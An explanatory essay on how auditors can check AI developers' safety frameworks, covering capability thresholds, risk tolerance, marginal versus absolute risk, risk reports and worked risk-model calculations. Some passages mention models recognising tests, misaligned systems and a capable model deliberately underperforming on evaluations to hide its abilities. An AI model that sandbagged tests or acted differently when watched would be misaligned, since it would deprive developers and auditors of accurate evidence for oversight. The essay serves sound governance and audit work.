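# Auditing AI developers' safety frameworks and the assumptions behind their thresholds

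## What safety frameworks promise and what an audit checks

A safety framework is a document describing how an AI developer will identify, measure and limit severe risks from its models. Four of the best known are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. Most frameworks centre on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which the developer must add protections or stop. The usual example is a model that could help a person with ordinary scientific training make a biological weapon. The developer commits to holding back such a model until it has measures in place against that use.

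*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, 2025) traces safety frameworks to 2023, when METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea and Anthropic adopted the first framework that September. OpenAI followed in December. In May 2024, at an international AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks, and four more joined them later. By December 2025, twelve had done so. The early frameworks were voluntary, but some laws now require them. California's Senate Bill 53, for instance, obliges large developers to write, publish and comply with one.

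Some companies address the legal duty in a second document. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which applies parts of its Preparedness Framework to Californian and European rules. The new document covers externally deployed models and only in some cases internal ones, whereas the Preparedness Framework also covers models still in development. Anyone checking OpenAI's conduct must therefore first decide which document to check it against.

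### The parts of a framework

A framework begins with a choice of risk domains. OpenAI tracks three: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. To be tracked, a capability must meet five criteria. There must be an identifiable path from the capability to harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the capability. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It must be new, meaning that nobody could cause it in the same way with older tools. It must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Meta omits the measurement criterion but otherwise uses nearly the same ones. It acknowledges that some catastrophic harms don't meet its criteria because they unfold gradually, and leaves those to other internal processes.

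The resulting lists differ. Google DeepMind includes large-scale manipulation of people. Anthropic's current policy has no cyberattack threshold, but it has one for misaligned systems (AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend) in positions of trust.

Within each domain, the developer works out risk scenarios, which are step-by-step accounts of how a model could lead to a specific harm, and derives thresholds from them. Google DeepMind, for example, says its staff analyse the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, then set the threshold at the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause it. All four companies have thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The Google wording in the table is from version 3.0 of its framework (September 2025), as quoted by METR. Version 3.1 (April 2026) also has a critical threshold in this domain and adds a lower "tracked" level for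 significant but less than severe risks.

| Developer | Threshold for chemical and biological weapons | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Known weapons: the model can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds". Novel weapons: it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" | Misuse filters, access controls and security at least as strong as the present ones, over a wider range of uses for novel weapons |
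| OpenAI, version 2 | High: "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices. Critical: it lets an expert create a "highly dangerous novel threat vector", or can itself make a weapon without human help | High: safeguards before release. Critical: no further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, wording of version 3.0 | The model gives "low to medium resourced actors uplift in reference scenarios", adding expected harm at severe scale | Safeguards until the company judges the remaining risk of external release acceptable |
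| Meta, version 2 | High: the model could "substantially contribute to any threat scenario", such as the spread of known weapons to "low and moderate skill actors" | Release only once safeguards bring the risk down to "moderate or lower" |

These thresholds sound alike, but they compare the model with different baselines. OpenAI measures a model's help to novices against the tools available in 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Google's baseline is a world without generative AI. The thresholds also rely on vague words, so two competent people could look at the same test results and disagree about whether the help was "significant" or "meaningful".

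Some developers try to set numerical thresholds for the automation of AI research. OpenAI counts a model as Critical if, for several months, it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time a generation took in 2024. Anthropic's threshold is met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It is also met if AI progress runs at double its previous rate, plausibly because of automation, in a way that points to still faster progress. Doubling means two years' progress in one. If computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, models gain ninefold, and a year at double the rate would bring a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Despite this detail, Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

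Developers can't safely test whether a model would enable a novice to build a weapon by letting one try, so they use stand-ins such as question sets, simulated tasks and trials with human participants. Google DeepMind runs what it calls early warning evaluations and sets an "alert threshold" that a model should reach before it reaches the actual threshold. When a model reaches the alert threshold, staff assess how close it is to the actual one. They may apply safeguards or, if they judge the model still distant and the risk acceptable, reset the alert threshold. Resetting it is sensible because a badly placed alert is of little use, but this also lets the company change the alert threshold after a model has reached it. An auditor would want to see the reasoning that staff wrote down at the time.

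Safeguards are measures that lower the risk from a capable model. Some apply to its use, such as filters that block dangerous requests and monitoring of what users do. Others protect the model's weights, the files that make it up, against theft. How much safeguarding is enough depends on the developer's risk tolerance, which is the amount of expected harm, or the probability of a named harm, that it will accept. The frameworks mostly describe this tolerance with words like "acceptable" and "sufficiently". Google DeepMind also considers what rivals have already released. It reasons that if other public models are as capable and have few protections, the marginal risk of its own release, meaning the risk added to what already exists, is probably low. The absolute risk, meaning the total risk from the model or the industry, could still be high.

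Company insiders make the final decisions under these frameworks. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group drawn from the company's leaders recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the process. At Meta, the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk decides whether to deploy. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026) criticises Google DeepMind's new governance section as thin and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment, with little accountability to outsiders.

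Developers can also amend their frameworks. All twelve frameworks that METR compared provide for updates, while only eight contain conditions for halting development. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its framework since 2023, five of them in 2026, and publishes a log of the changes. The latest version listed on its policy page is 3.4, in force since July (Anthropic, 2026). A reviewer therefore has to establish which version applied on the day of a given decision.

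OpenAI's handling of its Astra model shows the parts of a safety framework working together. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, after internal tests and expert assessments, the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. The company tightened security, extended monitoring to every use of the model as an agent, and paused work on Astra that did not yet meet the new controls. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a two-week pause in part of the company's training, said that its largest planned run remained on hold, and announced a revision of the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, confirmed the Critical rating. OpenAI released the model two days later with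 stronger protections against harmful cyber activity, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

### From thresholds to risk reports

Before Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it committed to reducing the absolute risk of its models to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. The company now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following those recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its chance to do safety research on the strongest models.

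Safety frameworks now rely heavily on risk reports, which are periodic written arguments, with evidence, about how much risk a developer's models pose. Anthropic has committed to publishing one every three to six months. Each covers all the models it has released as of a date no more than 30 days before publication, and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. A system card, by contrast, is published alongside a single new model and describes its tests. In a risk report, Anthropic has to set out its risk scenarios, the evidence about its models' abilities and behaviour, the safeguards in place and how well they work, and the absolute risk that remains. It must also explain whether the benefits justify that risk, and report any noteworthy departures from the practices it described in the previous report.

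Anthropic may argue that a model adds little to risks that rivals already create. If it judges the industry-wide risk high and relies partly on that argument, it must also publish an analysis of its competitors. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints board members, must approve the report along with the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy.

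Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is one example. Its section on misalignment makes eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that deliberately engineered misalignment poses little risk. It then lists limitations, such as the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes. Anthropic's own model, Claude, reviewed the assessment, and the report includes that review. The numbering lets a critic reject one claim and see how much of the conclusion depends on it.

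In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions, and he describes flexibility as the new policy's basic design principle. That flexibility makes an auditor's job harder. An auditor can answer yes or no to whether a company installed the safeguard it had promised, but whether the company's argument is strong enough is much harder to settle, and Anthropic admits that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment. Still, a risk report at least gives people reasoning they can attack, while an outsider can learn almost nothing from a bare threshold about why the company thinks it is safe below it.

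Other developers are moving the same way. Google DeepMind requires a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable, when it assesses the remaining risk from a model at one of its critical levels. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. It treats full safety cases, of the kind common in aviation or nuclear power, as a goal to build towards. Meta publishes a "preparedness report" with each major release.

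### What an auditor can ask

Suppose a developer states that its new model falls below the biological threshold, and that its filters would block dangerous requests in any case. Evaluation means giving the model tasks and scoring the results, and it is called third-party evaluation when an outside organisation does it. Verification establishes whether a particular statement is true, for example that the testers received the same model the company released, or that the filters were on. In an external audit, which is broader than either, outsiders with access to non-public information judge the developer's safety claims and practices against a standard. They may need both test results and verified facts to do so.

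An audit of a safety framework can examine whether the thresholds are set at the right level, whether the company followed its framework, whether the company's evidence is true and sufficient, and whether the company acted on what it found. An auditor needs different material to answer each question.

To judge where a threshold is set, an auditor needs to know the scenarios behind it and the value judgements about which harms count and how much. The published wording gives only part of this information. For example, Meta withholds the full steps of its scenarios while it works out how to balance transparency with security.

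A compliance review uses dated records of tests, approvals and policy versions to check whether a developer did what its own framework says. Anthropic commissions one from a third party about once a year, and specifies that it will look at "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". OpenAI's framework calls for a halt to development at the Critical level until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In the Astra case, OpenAI reported pausing the work that fell short of its new controls. A compliance reviewer would ask whether those controls met the Critical standard, and whether OpenAI had specified them before other work on the model went ahead.

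Evidence is harder to check. Under Anthropic's policy, external reviewers read a nearly complete risk report and publish their view of its reasoning, including whether the redactions (passages Anthropic removed from the public version) are reasonable. The company must hold such a review only when the Trust asks for one, or when a report covers models past the company's automated-research threshold and its redactions keep the public from judging its conclusions. The reviewers get the report and some time for follow-up questions, which is enough to find errors in the reasoning, but they could easily miss a false premise.

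To check whether a developer acted as its framework promised, the auditor has to come back later. OpenAI's leaders may reject a recommendation from the company's Safety Advisory Group, so the auditor would need to see the recommendation, the decision and what the company's engineers then did.

A company can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes Anthropic's disclosure, in its August risk report, that for 11 months it had run exchanges with contractors without its bioweapon classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. Anthropic followed its policy by disclosing the gap, but it also downgraded its February verdict, which it now considered too favourable. A reviewer who read only the February report would probably have missed the problem. Conversely, a developer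 that sets its threshold too high for any model to reach will have a perfect compliance record, and its test results may be accurate.

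## The assumptions behind a capability threshold

To find out whether a threshold is too high, an auditor has to examine the reasoning behind it. Developers rarely write out that reasoning in full, but they all make much the same assumptions. They assume that a certain harm is bad enough to count, that only so much of it is tolerable, and that a model could cause it in a certain way if it had a certain ability. They also assume that a test would detect that ability, that they will run the test often enough to catch it in time, and that safeguards will then keep the harm within the tolerable amount. If one of these assumptions is false, the threshold may not protect anyone.

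Some assumptions are factual, so evidence can count for or against them. Others are value assumptions, or judgements about what matters and how much. A virologist may know how much a model would help a novice, but expertise in virology doesn't determine how large a risk of an epidemic is acceptable. The table sorts the assumptions behind an imaginary threshold for biological weapons.

| Link in the argument | What the developer assumes | Kind of assumption |
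|---|---|---|
| Harm that counts | An attack that kills thousands of people is severe enough to plan for | Value |
| Tolerable amount | A small rise in the yearly chance of such an attack is acceptable | Value |
| Scenario | A science graduate could follow a model's advice to make and release a known pathogen | Factual |
| Ability needed | The model would have to guide a novice through the steps where novices usually fail | Factual |
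| Test | A model with that ability would score highly on questions about laboratory problems | Factual |
| Margin between tests | The model won't go from a safe score to a dangerous one before the next test | Factual, but how much margin is enough is a value judgement |
| Safeguards | Filters will stop nearly all dangerous requests | Factual, but how many failures are acceptable depends on the tolerable amount |

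### From tolerable harm to a test score

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) gave an early account of how to build this argument in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. They start from a risk threshold, which is a direct limit on how much risk is acceptable. For example, the chance of cybercriminals using a model to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. Such a limit is principled because it refers to the harm people care about, but it is hard to apply because nobody can yet estimate these chances reliably. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions about particular models. If risk estimates improve, companies could use risk thresholds more directly in these decisions.

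*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more demanding version. Developers would state their risk tolerance in numbers, ideally as probability multiplied by severity over a period of time. Where severity is hard to quantify, they could instead limit the probability of a described event, such as a 10 per cent chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. They would then choose one measurement as a sign of danger, such as the model's score on a set of hacking tasks, and another as a sign of protection, such as how often containment works. Experts would connect the scores to the harm. For instance, they might judge which tasks a model would have to complete before a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large company rose by ten percentage points.

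Any two of the tolerance, the danger score and the protection score determine the third. A developer with a strict tolerance and a very capable model needs excellent safeguards. If its safeguards are mediocre, it has to stop at a weaker model or accept more risk. When Campos and colleagues wrote in February 2025, no developer had stated a tolerance in this form, but each had set one implicitly through its choice of safeguards. An auditor who knows how capable the model is and how well its safeguards work can estimate, for an agreed scenario, how much risk the developer has accepted, and then ask whether anyone at the company would defend that figure.

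The best case for leaving the number out comes from *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It compares several things a threshold could measure. Computing power used in training is easy to measure, but a small, efficient model can be dangerous and a large one harmless. Estimated risk is closest to what matters, but AI has no accident record like aviation's and may fail in ways nobody has seen before. Capabilities fall between the two, since developers can test for them and they are closer to the harm than computing power is. The Forum admits that measuring capabilities doesn't account for how people will use a system after its release.

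That is a good reason to base everyday decisions on capability tests, and Koessler and colleagues agree, but it is a weaker reason for leaving the tolerance unstated. Whoever decided how much ability was too much must have had some view of the harm.

In practice, developers tend to express their risk tolerance in words rather than numbers, and in the standard that applies after a model reaches a capability threshold. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) separates the ability that triggers closer scrutiny from the standard a model must then meet before the company releases it or trains it further. OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Amazon requires them to "appropriately mitigate" it. By contrast, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends thresholds specific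 enough that several evaluators with the same resources would agree on whether a given model crosses them.

A developer can also decide that it has met a threshold without a test result showing it. Anthropic counts its threshold for automated AI research as met if it observes or expects progress at double the earlier rate. On 10 November 2026, the company announced in an amendment to its share prospectus that it had met this threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), it based the decision on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. In a system card dated one day earlier, Anthropic had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other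 the direction of the company's research. Acting on a forecast gives a developer more time to prepare, but an auditor then has to examine the forecast and cannot use a benchmark score to determine whether it is right.

### Which harms count, and who decides

The severity cut-off determines which scenarios a developer models, and a higher cut-off lets a model do more before it crosses the threshold. OpenAI's cut-off starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Britain's National Risk Register, which the Frontier Model Forum cites for comparison, classes more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds in damage as catastrophic. For novel biological weapons, Anthropic has in mind events at least as bad as COVID-19, which killed millions. If a model helped a skilled team create a new pathogen that killed 5,000 people before it died out, the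 harm would count under the British definition and OpenAI's but fall far short of Anthropic's.

A high cut-off can also remove an entire domain from a framework. In its February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic dropped radiological and nuclear weapons and its references to cyber operations without explanation. Williams and Freund suggest in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company may have come to see catastrophic harm from these risks as unlikely.

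A developer must also decide whether benefits can offset harms. The knowledge of biology that helps a model find new drugs also helps it with pathogens, so a limit that ignores benefits will sometimes prevent the release of a useful model. For example, a model might probably cause 50 deaths a year through misuse and prevent 500 through better medicine. A developer with a fixed limit of 20 expected deaths would not release it, but one that subtracts the deaths caused from the deaths prevented would. The second developer could also go on releasing more dangerous models as long as the benefits outweighed the harms.

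Anthropic weighs benefits in its risk reports. When it relies on comparisons with its rivals, those benefits can include its own ability to contribute to safety research and policy. An auditor should keep this benefit separate from medical ones, because it depends on the belief that the world is safer with Anthropic among the leading developers. Any competitor could believe the same about itself, and the belief is much harder to check than a claim about drugs.

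If releasing a model saves 500 people through better medicine but leads to 50 deaths, the people who die are not the ones who were saved. Most of the people an engineered epidemic would threaten have never bought anything from an AI company. The company earns the revenue from a release but would bear only a small part of the damage, so it will probably tolerate more risk than the public would. This leads to higher thresholds or weaker safeguards.

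Other industries don't leave this decision to the operator. Behrens and Özcan explain in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that nuclear regulators define the acceptable level of risk and operators have to prove that they meet it. In the United States, the chance of core damage must be below one in 10,000 per reactor per year, and the chance of a large radioactive release below one in a million. The French limit for reactor failure is ten times stricter than the American one. British regulators rely less on numbers and require operators to keep reducing risk until further reduction would be disproportionately costly. In aviation, Campos and colleagues note, the American regulator allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight by a single plane.

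Few people argue that AI companies should decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice, and Campos and colleagues want regulators to act through democratic processes. The Frontier Model Forum calls for public debate about acceptable trade-offs, while Anthropic thinks outside bodies should ideally judge whether a developer's safety arguments are adequate. Governments would not all set the same limit, as the French and American nuclear limits show, but voters could at least hold someone responsible for the one they got.

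Developers must often decide how to act when nobody can estimate the probabilities. Waiting for proof of danger in effect raises the threshold to the point where test results become unambiguous, while demanding proof of safety lowers it to the point where tests can no longer rule the danger out. OpenAI took the more cautious course with Astra, tightening its controls while still unsure whether the model had reached the Critical level, but another company could have done nothing in response to the same results.

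The argument for caution is that a false alarm delays a product, whereas a missed danger may cause irreversible harm, the kind that safety frameworks mostly cover. But nobody can prove a capable general-purpose model safe in every use, so a developer that insisted on proof might have to stop altogether while its rivals carried on.

### Absolute and marginal risk

If a developer looks only at marginal risk, its rivals' releases matter a great deal. Suppose that the yearly chance of some attack was 1 per cent in 2023, and that no company will release a model that adds more than one percentage point. Five companies then each release a model that adds 0.8 points. Each release is within the limit when compared with the risk just before it, but together they raise the chance of an attack to 5 per cent. If the companies had measured from 2023, the second release would have brought the total increase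 to 1.6 points and broken the limit. The Frontier Model Forum calls this gradual escalation "risk creep", and adds that one irresponsible developer can shift the baseline for everyone by releasing a risky model.

A baseline fixed in the past prevents this, but it makes developers answer for changes they didn't cause. If rivals have already raised the risk, holding back one more model may greatly disadvantage its developer and make hardly anyone safer. Dangers also change for reasons unrelated to AI.

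When the Forum compared its members in June 2025, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon all measured their models against what was already available. OpenAI allowed itself to relax its safeguards if a rival had released a similarly capable system without comparable protection, but only if OpenAI rigorously confirmed that the overall risk would not rise meaningfully, publicly acknowledged the change, and stayed more protective than the rival. An auditor can check whether OpenAI acknowledged the change, but whether an increase in risk is "meaningful" again depends on how much risk is tolerable.

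Anthropic's current policy makes some of its conduct depend on its position relative to competitors. If the company has, or will imminently have, a model past its automated-research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay its work until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead. It also commits to acknowledging when its models pose significant absolute risk, even if they add little to the risk competitors' models already pose. The company concedes that it will often lack the information to know which competitive situation it is in. An auditor may know even less, since competitors hold most of the relevant evidence.

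Williams and Freund, who write for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, disliked Anthropic's rewrite at first but came to view it more favourably. Under the old policy, they explain, crossing a threshold would have obliged the company to install very costly safeguards or pause, which gave it a reason not to declare the threshold crossed. The policy also made an exception for cases where a rival went ahead without equivalent protection, and Anthropic would have been tempted to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small, even when it wasn't, in order to use that exception. They think it is better for a company to admit its constraints than to leave a commitment in its policy that it won't follow.

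They also give reasons for concern. A pause would have credibly signaled that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and might have moved others to act. Publishing a report that calls the risk unacceptably high while releasing the model anyway won't have the same effect. Other companies may weaken their commitments too, without offering more transparency in exchange. And if the problem is that no company can safely slow down alone, Anthropic's own logic suggests it should push harder for regulation.

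Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, puts less weight on binding promises. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he writes that one of the original goals was to make companies work urgently on safeguards. A policy could do that as long as falling short of it would be embarrassing. If so, an auditor should ask whether a threshold still creates that pressure, because a company can remove the pressure by making its commitments easier to meet.

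### The charge of unreasonable confidence

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, is the most sweeping criticism of these arguments. It is part of a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) series in which authors give their own views. The paper reviews five frameworks in the versions current up to early 2025, and the companies have since replaced at least four of those versions. Collman, Rogero and Brewer consider extinction-level disasters from AI research very likely, but argue that even a reader who expects far milder catastrophes should find the frameworks inadequate.

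Collman and colleagues object that companies list the dangers they can foresee and then act as if the list were complete. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic said it would make a compelling case that it had overlooked no scenario with substantial risk. Yet it left highly persuasive models out of its commitments because it did not understand them well enough. Collman and colleagues argue that a poorly understood risk is not necessarily a small one. They also doubt Google DeepMind's method of finding the smallest set of abilities that a given harm requires, because several different abilities might each be enough. A model could help someone engineer a pathogen through practical knowledge of biology, a general talent for learning new skills, or skill at planning and delegating.

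Defenders of thresholds can answer that nobody can model everything. Koessler and colleagues recommend starting with a limited number of scenarios for that reason. Campos and colleagues would add open-ended red-teaming, in which testers look for dangers without keeping to preset categories, and would revise the scenarios after each discovery. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic treats the sufficiency of its threat modelling as a claim that needs its own argument. But none of these steps measures the scenarios that everyone has missed.

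Tests can also miss capabilities. A test shows only the least a model can do, because better prompting or further training may bring out more, and a capable model might deliberately underperform. Collman and colleagues accuse the companies of treating a low score as proof of low ability. For example, OpenAI's 2023 framework called for new tests whenever effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with efficiency, had more than doubled. Collman and colleagues object that nobody knows whether a 1.5-fold increase could be enough to cross a threshold. Developers usually respond by leaving a margin, as Google DeepMind does with its alert thresholds, and by giving the model tools during the test so that it performs closer to its best. A margin works well if ability grows steadily, but it helps much less if ability jumps or the model conceals what it can do.

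Collman and colleagues also want each company to publish numerical estimates of the total risk it creates, how reliable its safeguards are, and how often its tests miss a danger or raise a false alarm. They want it to state how much remaining risk it accepts, and to explain how it arrived at each figure. The Frontier Model Forum, though not responding to them directly, gives the main objection, which is that nobody can produce reliable estimates because there is no historical data and the ways to fail are unfamiliar. Collman and colleagues think a poor estimate that admits wide uncertainty is still better than none, and say companies should publish the numbers largely so that people can challenge them.

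The Forum argues convincingly against using a rough estimate to approve a release, but less convincingly against publishing one. Two companies can both describe their risk as "acceptable" when one puts the yearly chance of catastrophe at one in a hundred and the other at one in a million, and readers would want to know which figure a company had in mind. The figure would be useful only if the company also showed how it was derived, because a company can choose assumptions that lead to a comfortable result.

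Collman and colleagues also suspect that the gaps are deliberate, since an honest estimate could frighten investors and invite regulation, though they admit that they can only guess at the mixture of motives and mistakes involved. A milder version of the suspicion is easier to accept, given what Williams and Freund say about Anthropic's old policy. If a company faces serious consequences for crossing a threshold, it has a reason to conclude that it hasn't crossed it.

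### Auditing the assumptions step by step

Auditors have no accepted standard for judging a threshold. According to *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), it was still unclear in August 2025 which specific thresholds would be appropriate. The practical starting point is therefore the developer's own reasoning. The auditor writes each link in the argument as a sentence that somebody could deny, such as "novices fail mainly because they lack expert advice". The auditor also records the source of each assumption, whether it is factual or a value judgment, and whether the developer stated it or the auditor inferred it. If the developer has given no reason, the auditor can fairly infer the most plausible assumption that would make the threshold sensible, then ask the company whether it agrees.

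The next step is to state a scenario for every threshold, including the people involved, their resources, and what the model contributes at each stage. Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons are an example. For known weapons, Anthropic seems to have in mind someone with an undergraduate science degree, working alone or in a small group. For novel weapons, it imagines a team with millions of dollars and people with recent doctorates from leading programmes. Without the model, this team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

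After writing down the scenarios, the auditor looks for ways to cause the same harm without crossing the threshold. For example, an experienced microbiologist working on a known pathogen has far more than basic training, and her weapon isn't novel. A model might save her months of work but be of little use to a science graduate, and so cross neither of Anthropic's thresholds as worded. Anthropic could answer that a model this helpful to her would soon help novices too, or that very few people with her skills want to kill anyone. Both answers may well be right, but they are further factual assumptions and belong on the auditor's list.

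The auditor can find other gaps by changing one part of a scenario at a time. The attacker might use two models together, or a model plus a specialised biology tool. Several attacks might each fall below the severity cut-off but together exceed it. Someone inside the company might have access to the model without its filters. The model might also contribute a different ability from the one under test. For example, an auditor would learn little from biology questions if the model's contribution was to plan the project and divide the work among unsuspecting contractors.

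Finally, the auditor takes the developer's conclusion, for example that a new model is below the threshold, and asks which assumption would have to be false for the conclusion to fail. The test questions may have measured book knowledge while the scenario depends on practical help, or the testers may have used weaker prompts than a determined attacker would. The auditor should first investigate assumptions that have little evidence behind them and that the conclusion depends on heavily. If the developer says the model is safe both because it lacks the ability and because the filters work, the auditor should check whether a single mistake could undermine both claims.

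Unlike a factual assumption, a value assumption can't be shown to be false, but an auditor can repeat the assessment with another defensible choice, such as a lower severity cut-off, a baseline fixed in 2023, or no credit for benefits. If the verdict stays the same, people who disagree about that value can still agree about the model. If the verdict changes, the auditor should report which choice it depends on, who made that choice, and whether the developer disclosed it. An outsider with the right expertise can do much of this from published documents, but checking factual assumptions about tests and safeguards usually requires records that only the developer has.

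## Scenario models and expert estimates of risk

Writing out a scenario shows an auditor which assumptions a threshold depends on. Estimating how much harm to expect if those assumptions are true also requires putting numbers on the scenario's steps. Nuclear and aerospace engineers have long done this through probabilistic risk assessment, in which they trace the sequences of events that could end in an accident, estimate the probability of each event, and combine the estimates. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) adapt the practice to AI. They argue that probabilities give an incomplete picture of a risk unless they rest on scenarios, and that weighing the risk against its costs and benefits requires probabilities as well as scenarios.

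They also treat a model's test score as an input to the estimate rather than the estimate itself. A high score on hacking tasks indicates what the model can do, but not how many criminals will use it, whom they will attack or how much damage they will do.

### A worked calculation

A very simple risk model multiplies four numbers:

expected yearly harm = attempts × added chance of success × damage per success × share of attempts not blocked by safeguards

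The added chance of success is how much a model raises the probability that an attack succeeds. If 2 per cent of attacks succeed without the model and 3 per cent succeed with it, the added chance is one percentage point.

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that criminals try to use a model for one kind of cyberattack 100 times a year, that each success causes $1 billion of damage, and that safeguards block 90 per cent of the attempts to get help. The tolerance is $50 million of expected harm a year. Ten attempts get past the safeguards and would cause $10 billion of damage if they all succeeded, and $50 million is 0.5 per cent of that. The model may therefore add at most 0.5 percentage points to the chance of success. The developer would then have to work out which test score corresponds to that increase and set its capability threshold there.

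| Attempts blocked | Tolerated harm per year | Most the model may add to the chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | $50 million | 0.5 percentage points |
| 50 per cent | $50 million | 0.1 percentage points |
| 90 per cent | $500 million | 5 percentage points |

If an auditor finds that the filters stop only half the attempts, the limit falls to a fifth of its previous value. A higher tolerance raises the limit tenfold, even though the model and the criminals are unchanged.

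Now suppose the developer's model adds one percentage point. With 90 per cent of attempts blocked, the expected harm is $100 million a year, twice the tolerance, so the model fails on absolute risk. But if rivals' models already add 0.8 points, the developer can argue that its own model adds only 0.2. The expected harm is then $20 million a year, so the model passes on marginal risk.

The $20 million figure is right only if attackers can already get help from the rivals' models whenever they want it. Suppose instead that the rivals also block 90 per cent of attempts, that the two sets of filters fail independently, and that attackers blocked by one company can try another. The rivals' models alone then add an average of 0.08 points per attempt. Once the new model is available, a tenth of attackers get its full point of help, and a tenth of the remainder get 0.8 points from a rival, for an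 overall average of 0.172 points. The difference is 0.092 points, or $92 million a year, so the model fails again. An auditor told that rivals' models are just as capable should therefore ask how well protected those models are.

### Many scenarios in broad bands

The formula covers one kind of attack, but a general-purpose model could contribute to thousands of different harms. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) deliberately choose breadth over depth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one.

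The method is a workbook. Assessors start with information about the system, such as its design, safeguards, intended uses and test results. They go through a list of its capabilities, areas of knowledge, tools and access, and the parts of society it could affect. For each item, they imagine the highest level plausible for that system, hold everything else fixed, and ask what harm would become possible. They write the answer as a chain of causes, working forwards from the capability or backwards from the harm.

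Next, they place each scenario in one of six bands for severity and one of nine for likelihood. The likelihood bands run from odds of one in ten or better down to less than one in a trillion. To choose a band, assessors can break the scenario into steps:

chance of harm = chance that the capability exists × chance that someone misuses it, if it exists × chance that the misuse causes harm

If three steps had probabilities of 50, 10 and 2 per cent, to use invented figures, multiplying them would give 0.1 per cent, or one in a thousand. Test results can support the estimates for individual steps. For instance, if testers got past a safety filter in 30 per cent of their attempts, assessors could count that as partial evidence for the step in which an attacker does the same. Assessors record their reasons and assumptions as they go.

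A fixed table converts each pair of bands into a risk level from 0 to 9. The output is a report card with the highest level for each group of items, a grid showing the number of scenarios in each band, and a log of the reasoning. When assessors disagree, they compare assumptions and may revise their estimates. The result uses the highest remaining estimate.

Taking the maximum prevents an average from hiding one alarming scenario, but it can make a less thorough developer look safer, because a team that examines 500 scenarios will tend to report a higher maximum than a team that examines 50. The maximum also doesn't reflect how risk adds up across scenarios, since 40 scenarios at level 5 produce the same headline figure as one. An auditor who compares two report cards should look at the grid and the log as well as the headline figure.

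### From a benchmark score to a sum of money

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) instead model a few scenarios in detail. They work at SaferAI, which studies how to manage AI risk, and have mostly tested their six-step method on cyberattacks.

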